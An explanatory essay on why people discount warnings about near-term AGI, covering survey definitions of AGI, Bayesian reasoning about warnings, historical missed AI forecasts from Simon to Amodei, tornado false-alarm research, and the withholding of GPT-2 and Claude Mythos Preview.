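# Why warnings about near-term AGI are discounted, and what makes AI timelines credible

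## What it means to discount a warning about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it, and some of their executives and researchers say it could arrive within a few years. Some also say it could be dangerous and might even cause human extinction. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. Timelines are most useful when they give a probability for each year rather than a single date.

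Discounting a warning about AGI means giving it less weight than the speaker asks for, and many people who hear these warnings do so. Some observers see this as a failure of imagination and others as a sensible response to people with something to sell, and each description fits some cases. To tell the cases apart, we first need to know what the date in a warning refers to.

### What the date refers to

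*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey, run in autumn 2023, asked one random subset when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked another random subset about "full automation of labor", defined as when the same holds for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

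That is a gap of 69 years between two events that should be close together. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what produced the gap, and they do not attribute all of it to the definitions. Only the task question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have assumed that the occupation question covered physical work or required actual adoption. The form of the question mattered even when the definition stayed the same. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put the midpoint for high-level machine intelligence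 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away.

The gap persisted in the survey that followed the 2023 one. AI Impacts, the research group behind the series, collected answers in December 2024 and published this newest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the earlier data, found evidence that the press and other writers had reported the nearer task date far more widely than the occupation date. Readers who later learn of the occupation date have some reason to feel misled, although nobody falsified anything.

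The delay between a capability and its effects also causes confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, separates three moments: when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

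In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately estimates the delay before AI actually does even half of those jobs, and gives an even chance that it lasts less than ten years. Reporting his view as "AGI in 2034" leaves out this delay, as well as the 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and the 25% chance that it doesn't arrive by 2045.

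Current forecasts for AGI run from the present day to the end of the century, and a few people say never. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new model, Astra, may open the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of Bloomberg's reporting. In a small October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 3.9% that nobody can build it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts), both on condition that AGI arrives before 2100. These forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. The Cybernews poll asked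 about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about one that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

### Doubting the date, ranking the danger low, distrusting the speaker

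A person who doubts the date in a warning disagrees with the speaker about the state of the technology. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of the researchers said that AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, and the timing of breakthroughs is hard to predict. Someone who holds that view can still believe that the speaker is honest and the eventual danger is real. The evidence that would change their mind is evidence about technical progress.

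Other people accept the danger, and perhaps even the date, but put something else first. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) emphasizes a contrast in a YouGov poll for Yahoo News, in which 53% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, while most chatbot users called the tools helpful. The contrast is weaker evidence of this than it looks. One person giving up a chatbot doesn't noticeably change the risk, so people can use chatbots and still fear AI. Answering "somewhat likely" also requires no sacrifice, so it shows little about what respondents would give up to prevent extinction.

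People give better evidence that they rank a warning low when they say what they would attend to instead. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the coder who read thousands of researchers' written answers found their worries more immediate and more social than talk of extinction suggests. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Their argument does not depend on any particular timeline. Sarma and colleagues make the more general point that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts may still act differently, because they weigh security against innovation differently.

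To distrust a warning is to doubt the speaker's reasons for giving it. AI companies raise money by promising very powerful systems, so a claim that frightens the public may also impress investors. Some insiders concede this. The non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. When the talk turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged suspicion, pointing out that a lab pays her. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech site SMARTmania, reports her remark and notes that her colleague Neel Nanda puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. He says he would leave if he did not believe that his work reduces the risk.

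In practice, people can hold one of these attitudes without the others. Someone who distrusts AI companies can fear AI because they think the companies are reckless, and disbelieve what the companies say about dates for the same reason. Another person can consider Phuong and Nanda entirely sincere but wrong about the technology. A third can accept that the warning is honest and the date is right, and still conclude that housing or war matters more this year. A poll on fear is therefore a poor guide to trust, and neither fear nor trust shows how people rank the danger against other problems.

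### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief. Under this rule, how strongly a person should believe a claim after seeing evidence depends on how strongly they believed it before and on how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here N stands for "AGI is near", under a fixed definition and date, and W stands for "the company issues a warning". The vertical bar means "given that".

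P(N | W) = P(W | N) × P(N) / [P(W | N) × P(N) + P(W | not N) × P(not N)]

P(N) is the prior, the listener's belief before hearing the warning. The fraction P(W | N) / P(W | not N) is the likelihood ratio. If the listener states the prior as odds, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged.

The numbers in this example are invented. A listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is near. A company would issue a public warning 90% of the time if AGI were near and 80% of the time if it were not, because warnings also bring attention, investment and a hearing from legislators. In 1,000 such situations, AGI is near in 100, and the company warns in 90 of those. It also warns in 720 of the other 900. AGI is therefore near in 90 of the 810 situations with a warning, or 11%, so hearing the warning raises the listener's estimate by about one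 percentage point.

Now suppose that an independent laboratory runs a test that would come out positive with probability 0.6 if AGI were near and 0.1 if it were not. The result would be positive in 60 of the 100 situations where AGI is near and 90 of the 900 where it is not. AGI is near in 60 of those 150 situations, so a positive result should raise the listener's probability that AGI is near from 10% to 40%. When AGI is near, the test is less likely to come out positive than the company is to issue a warning (0.6 against 0.9). A positive result is still much stronger evidence than the warning, because it seldom occurs when AGI is not near.

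The listener who stops at 11% has discounted the company's warning almost entirely and has made no mistake. The company may be sincere and right, but this listener thinks it would probably have given the same warning even if AGI were not near. A second listener who puts the probability of that at only 0.2 should move to 33% after the same warning. The two agree about AI and about the rule for updating, but they differ on how readily the company issues warnings, so further argument about the technology will not resolve their disagreement.

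Silence from a company that warns readily would be more informative than a warning, and should lower the first listener's estimate from 10% to about 5%. Warnings from several such companies also add less than one might expect. If ten companies with the same habits all warned at once, the listener's estimate would rise to 27% if each decided independently. Companies that compete for the same investors and read each other's announcements do not decide independently, so the true figure would be lower.

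Selection can weaken testimony as evidence even when every speaker is honest. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and those who agreed were mostly people with something to say. SMARTmania reports that the organisers themselves say the sample is not representative. Palisade could probably have filled its interview series whether a tenth of lab employees were afraid or most of them were. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of how many insiders are afraid, though they are good evidence that some are and why.

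Under Bayes' rule, a likelihood ratio slightly above 1 justifies ignoring a warning, but not treating it as a sign that AGI is far off, as people who call such warnings hype sometimes do. That requires a ratio below 1, which means the company is more likely to warn when AGI is not near, perhaps because progress has stalled and it needs to reassure investors. If the probability of a warning is 0.6 when AGI is near and 0.8 when it is not, a listener who gave near-term AGI a 10% chance should lower that to about 8%. The company may behave this way, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

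Two people can respond correctly to the same good evidence and still be far apart. A positive result on the invented test should move a listener who began at 1% to about 6%, and one who began at 50% to 86%. How much priority to give the warning is a separate question. Someone who ends at 11% may still think that such a chance of something so large deserves a great deal of preparation.

A speaker who wants more credence has to lower the probability that they would have given the same warning if AGI were far away. They can do something that a person who did not believe the warning would be reluctant to do, such as giving up pay, or state beforehand which result would make them withdraw the warning. The obvious evidence for listeners to use in estimating that probability is the record of earlier decades, when people said AGI was near and it was not.

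## Missed dates since 1957, and what false alarms do to later warnings

AI researchers have been predicting dates for human-level machines since the 1950s, and the dates that fell in the last century all passed without such a machine. People who doubt today's warnings often cite this history, but some of the quotations in the usual list of failed predictions are doubtful, and some of the forecasts had no clear test.

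### Simon, Minsky and their contemporaries

In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them. One was that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", but IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Simon also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem by 1967, and none did.

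The other two predictions had no resolution, the point at which a forecast can be judged right or wrong by a rule set in advance. One was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements". The other was that critics would find considerable aesthetic value in music written by a computer. Simon said in the same talk that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions aesthetically interesting, so a generous grader could have counted the music prediction as correct on the day Simon made it.

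Simon also wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this line to 1965, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traced it to a 1960 text, which puts the deadline at 1980. That prediction also failed, though the surrounding passage narrows the claim. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in handling rough physical surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service, so he was not forecasting a world without human jobs.

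The most quoted missed date is attributed to Marvin Minsky of MIT, who may never have given it. In a Life magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the "general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest. Darrach added that many of Minsky's colleagues thought fifteen years more realistic. Minsky denied the quotation and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to take the denial seriously. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the robot's name. He also described watching the robot perform a task, but Bert Raphael, who worked on it, said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

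Minsky's documented statements are less precise. He wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, his prediction failed in the 1990s. The mathematician I. J. Good gave more exact dates, but moved them later. In 1962 he guessed that machines would begin designing better machines in 1978, setting off an explosion in science. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

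These men did not speak for everyone in the field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The first two groups were wrong, but the largest group's prediction, some time after 2022, has not been proven wrong.

Some people at the time rightly discounted the optimists. At a panel in 1961, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, heard John McCarthy and Minsky argue that he underrated the machines. He replied that he was "not at all converted" and asked how long he would have to wait to see their bets settled. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser guesses that he himself might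 have joined the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40.

After about 1973, few experts discussed AGI as a medium-term possibility, so it is also not quite true that they have always put it twenty years away. The forecasts Muehlhauser examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn each other about inflated expectations.

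### Radiologists and self-driving cars

On 24 November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". *Should I have become a radiologist?* (Kawthalkar) quotes him as saying it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he allowed ten years at most. The five-year deadline fell in 2021, and the ten-year one falls in November 2026.

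Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has instead grown by about 10% in ten years, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

It is harder to say whether the forecast about the technology failed. Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read the scans, which lay within his expertise, from his advice to stop training people, which depended on much outside it. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* credits Hinton with a correct prediction, saying that AI now matches or exceeds physicians' performance. But Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa,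 notes that most of these models look for only one finding in one type of image. A program can beat a radiologist at spotting lung nodules on a chest scan and still be unable to report on everything else the scan shows.

Hinton now calls his prediction "way early". Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes a June 2026 interview in which he named two mistakes. He had not foreseen that cheaper reading would lead hospitals to do more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who interpreted scans all day and never talked to anyone. According to figures Gans cites, diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. American public health insurance also pays for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, according to Business Today's *AI job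 losses or new opportunities?* (2026).

Radiology residents train for five or six years, so if medical schools had taken the advice and stopped admitting them in 2016, new specialists would have begun to run short in about 2021, while demand for scans was rising. A radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of replacement may still be putting students off. People who urge others to act on early warnings just in case should weigh this kind of harm.

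Makers of self-driving cars also set dates in those years. Ford announced in 2016 that its fully autonomous cars would carry ride-hailing passengers in 2021, but Argo AI, the company it was funding to develop the technology, closed in 2022. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's first paid rides came in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in the passenger seat. Yet Waymo, a sister company of Google, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. Anyone who inferred from Ford's and Tesla's missed dates that driverless taxis were decades away was wrong.

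### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing "90% of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. The first deadline therefore fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026. He added that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do.

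The 90% forecast failed if "the code" has its plain meaning of all the code that anyone writes. Google has some of the best AI tools and strong reasons to use them. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2025 that well over 30% of its new code involved AI suggestions. It is not credible that ordinary employers, most of whom adopt such tools later than Google, reached 90% by September.

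Amodei defended the forecast in October 2025, saying that it held inside Anthropic and at some companies that work with it, which is a much narrower claim. Anthropic sells the tool and employs people who are unusually keen to use it, so its own share is weak evidence about a bank or a hospital. Outsiders also could not audit the figure.

The answer also depends on the unit. A count of every line an AI generates includes scripts that somebody runs once and deletes, which a count of lines in finished products leaves out. When a programmer types half a line and accepts a suggestion for the rest, either the programmer or the AI could get the credit. Amodei named neither a population nor a unit, so he could claim success while critics called the forecast dead wrong. For the twelve-month part, he said only that AI "may" be writing nearly all code, so strictly no outcome could have refuted it.

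I would count the 90% forecast as a miss, on the ground that a speaker who means his own company should say so.

### What a missed date is evidence of

Someone in 1990 could have argued from Simon's missed deadline that no computer would become chess champion that decade. Every forecast of a machine champion that had come due by then had failed, but the conclusion would still have been wrong. Until a technology arrives, every predicted arrival date that passes is a miss, whether or not the technology will eventually arrive. A string of misses therefore does little to show whether it will.

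The record is evidence about the people who give dates. A listener who thought that a company seldom warns without cause may conclude from it that the company warns readily. In the first section's invented example, a warning would then raise the listener's estimate from 10% to only 11%, instead of 33%, but the listener would still have no reason to go below 10%.

Sceptics can argue that repeated misses suggest building AGI involves obstacles that forecasters did not see, and that today's forecasters may be overlooking some too. A 1982 article in Fortune, which Muehlhauser quotes, warned of the "first-step fallacy", in which researchers whose simple program works conclude that they are on the way to a truly intelligent machine. This is a better argument than counting failures, but its strength depends on how much today's systems resemble those of the 1960s. Someone who thinks today's systems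 generalise far better will give the old misses less weight, and nobody can tell from the dates alone who is right.

Scott Alexander criticizes a looser version of the track-record argument in *Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). Some people answer fears about AI by recounting that people once feared coffee, and coffee turned out fine. Alexander tries several ways of reading this as an argument and finds that none works. Nobody disputes that people sometimes fear harmless things, and one example cannot show that feared things are usually harmless. Missed AI dates are more relevant because they concern the same technology, but "they were wrong before" still does not establish that "it will not happen".

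Believers in near-term AGI like to cite Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, who said in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction that same month, and physicists ran the first reactor in 1942. Sceptics reply that people tell this story because Rutherford turned out to be wrong, and that nobody keeps a list of the times an expert called something impossible and was right.

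They are right, and their objection also applies to the list that begins with Simon and Minsky, since people who compile failed predictions seldom include Shannon's. Shannon thought that technological prophecies are "more often than not, far too conservative", and some recent forecasts of AI progress have underestimated its speed. Getting beyond competing anecdotes requires collecting predictions without first checking how they turned out.

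### Counting the predictions

Armstrong and Sotala made the best-known attempt in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They used a database of 257 AI predictions made from 1950 onwards, which two researchers had compiled from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the middle answer where several experts had replied.

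The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala tested the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, and the data did not support it. Only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose lifespans they could estimate chose a date within five years of their own expected death. They found better support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. They concluded that experts predicted no differently from amateurs, and that current predictions looked just like the 15 that had already failed.

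*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the conclusion about experts rests on a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala both accept. The column they read as "expert or not" seems to have recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters properly, the groups differed. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The samples were very small, but the results fit a selection effect that AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* describes. People who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it, so researchers' views probably lean early, perhaps by decades.

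AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. A prediction can fail only once its date has passed, so the failures in 2012 came mostly from early forecasters who had picked near dates. Later forecasters had no failures yet, whatever dates they had picked. If this skewed subset still looks like the whole collection, the later forecasters must have behaved differently from the earlier ones, but Armstrong and Sotala inferred the opposite.

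Forecasters before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead, although the six who published before 1980 were more optimistic. AI Impacts points out that reasonable beliefs can produce this pattern, so it does not by itself show that forecasters ignore the evidence and just add twenty years to the current date. Someone who gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived would have a 50% date about 20 years away in 1960, 1980 and 2000. Keeping the same estimate for forty years does suggest that the forecaster learned nothing about AI in that time, but the date can recede without any dishonesty or carelessness.

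Most predictions in the collection have not failed. In the cleaned version, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the typical forecaster expected human-level AI to become more likely than not by 2037. The predictions are also not independent of one another. Muehlhauser classified 65 of them and found that 46 came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

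The wide disagreement that Armstrong and Sotala's study found still stands, as does their advice to put much more uncertainty into any timeline. That advice can also count against sceptics of near-term AGI. Someone who was sure that AGI would come between 2060 and 2080, and who now spreads that belief over a wider range, has to give more probability to 2030 as well as to 2110.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

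A false alarm is a warning of an event that did not happen by the stated time. It may lower trust by more or less than it should. Nobody has measured this effect for warnings about AGI, but researchers have studied it for tornadoes and other hazards.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. With other factors held constant, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people took shelter, so they had to infer from the casualties that people had stopped responding.

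Surveys give mixed evidence on how false alarms might weaken responses to later warnings. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), asked residents of a tornado-prone region how accurate they thought their warnings were, then compared the answers with official records. People who perceived more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a future warning. Their perceptions only partly followed the actual record. Joseph Trainor and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), found no reliable link between a county's real false-alarm ratio and the ratio its residents perceived. People in counties with more false alarms were still less likely to have protected themselves. Residents also disagreed about what a false alarm is, and some may not have counted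 a warning as false if a tornado touched down nearby.

An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads. Participants faced a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. They followed the advice on salting less, and made worse decisions, when it had produced many false alarms, but modest reductions in the false-alarm rate made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

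Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have studied near misses, in which only luck prevented disaster. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. Participants rated a manager whose mission escaped failure by luck about as highly as one whose mission simply succeeded, and higher than one whose mission failed. In later work with Matthew Cronin on hazards including hurricanes and oil drilling, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

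These findings are hard to apply to AGI. Tornadoes come back every year, so residents can learn roughly how often warnings are right. AGI has no such history, and a missed date is a near miss only if AGI almost arrived, which people can seldom determine. Sheltering from a tornado also takes less than an hour, whereas responding to a warning about AGI may require a government to restrict an industry for years, so even a small loss of trust could matter more.

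AGI warnings also differ from tornado warnings in who issues them. One public agency issues American tornado warnings, and it sells nothing to the people it warns. Warnings about AGI come from rival companies, academics and campaigners, and a listener who does not tell them apart may blame a careful forecaster for a date that a journalist attributed to Minsky in 1970. Stating probabilities might help, as it did with icy roads, if the public hears them. If a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and it does not arrive, the forecast was not a false alarm, but anyone who heard only "AGI by 2030" will think it was.

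## GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: warnings read as advertising

A company can also warn people without naming a date, by refusing to release a model it has built. This should carry more weight than a speech, because the company gives up any revenue from selling the model. OpenAI held back GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. In 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Critics called both decisions marketing. Neither company claimed that its model was AGI, but people who think a company exaggerates the danger of its current model will probably also doubt what it says about AGI.

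### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word and can then write text of its own. OpenAI reported in *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, but it sometimes described fires burning under water. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI released a version about 8% of that size and a technical paper, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset.

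OpenAI said it feared that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away private information such as passwords). The company called its decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what researchers should publish.

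Much of the press left these qualifications out of its headlines. Zeus News records that Wired called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public" and that the Guardian told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo. OpenAI's representatives later said that they had been unable to rule out that the model was dangerous, but had not known that it was, and that they were concerned about AI text generators in general.

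Many researchers were annoyed. Matt Gardner, who works on language processing, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had, and concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the widely used Keras software library, was among those who called the affair a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, thought that withholding the model would do little to stop malicious people from copying it and would mainly hurt students and academics with few resources.

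The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticized OpenAI on grounds that did not depend on the company's motives. It said OpenAI had published a list of possible misuses without a rigorous risk assessment, and that outsiders without access to the model could not tell how dangerous it was. EFF also objected to the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. There, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. But no maker could fix the public's vulnerability to fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the full model.

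OpenAI also had defenders. A former OpenAI intern, writing in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), recalled searching the output of a 2016 dialogue model for a single plausible sentence, and was shocked by how well GPT-2 wrote. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* rejected the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that many machine-learning researchers saw the decision to withhold the full model as a deliberate attempt to attract attention, while people who work on AI policy mostly approved. The two groups were partly judging different things, since the policy people welcomed the precedent even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

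### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI announced that it would release larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. It released a model with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile it gave four outside research groups access to the larger models so they could study the risks.

The groups found that some of OpenAI's fears about the model's abilities were reasonable. In a Cornell University study that OpenAI described in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen which GPT-2 articles to show, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

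Finding that a model can produce propaganda does not show that anyone will use it that way. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". According to Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the company had monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding and no sign of writing code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning may itself have prompted some people to consider misusing the model. The discussion had declined by mid-May.

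Solaiman and colleagues concluded that less skilled people were a less immediate threat than they had thought, which counts against the original warning. But they also said they could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals, and for nearly all of the nine months people could misuse only the smaller versions or someone's copy of the full model. OpenAI's monitors would therefore have seen much the same thing whether the delay prevented harm or there was no harm to prevent.

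By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University who had helped rebuild it, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had adopted a staged release for a similar model, applauded the intent but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said that if researchers ever managed to build AGI, they would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

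### How a warning comes to look like an advertisement

A text generator must write well to flood the internet with convincing lies, so a company that warns of such a flood is also praising its product. Investors and customers want powerful models, and some will take the warning as good news, so a company that sells the model, or plans to, may profit from the fear. Critics can therefore dismiss the warning as advertising without evidence that the danger is imaginary.

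Only some dangers imply that a product is powerful. If a company admitted that its medical chatbot often recommended the wrong dose, the danger would be serious, but nobody would take the admission for an advertisement. A warning about AGI always invites that suspicion because the danger comes from the machine's ability. But fear can also cost a company money if legislators respond with regulation or customers stay away. Not every speaker has something to sell, either. VentureBeat still called OpenAI a nonprofit in February 2019, although MIT Technology Review was calling it a for-profit by August.

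People with nothing to sell can also hype a technology. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on the hype around a technology and adds to it. He mainly objects to critics who believe a seller's boasts and turn them into fears. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained in 2024 that academics who criticize the harms of technology often study fashionable inventions that few people use yet.

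*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies Vinsel's idea to "emotion AI", software that supposedly detects people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, which would be possible only if the software worked. Campaigners then shifted attention to the harm it was already doing. An employer who rejects applicants because of the software's guesses harms them even if the guesses are worthless, and a law written only to prevent manipulation might not cover that employer.

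Anyone who calls a warning criti-hype assumes that the technology cannot do what its sellers claim. If it can, a critic who repeats the claim is reporting a real danger. Deciding whether the term fits therefore requires separate assessments of what emotion AI and language models can do.

In May 2023 many leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Some reactions were hostile. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Nature editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and a Washington Post article whose sources thought such claims sounded closer to religion than to research. In June Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the focus on extinction, questioned how much serious attention these worries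 deserved. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that such criticism appeared mostly in the media and that hardly any scholarly work had developed it systematically.

The 2023 statement is a difficult case for anyone who thinks such warnings are sales talk. It mentioned no product and gave no date. A commercial motive might explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, since they had models to sell, but it does not explain why Geoffrey Hinton signed it after announcing earlier that month that he was leaving Google. Many university professors signed it too.

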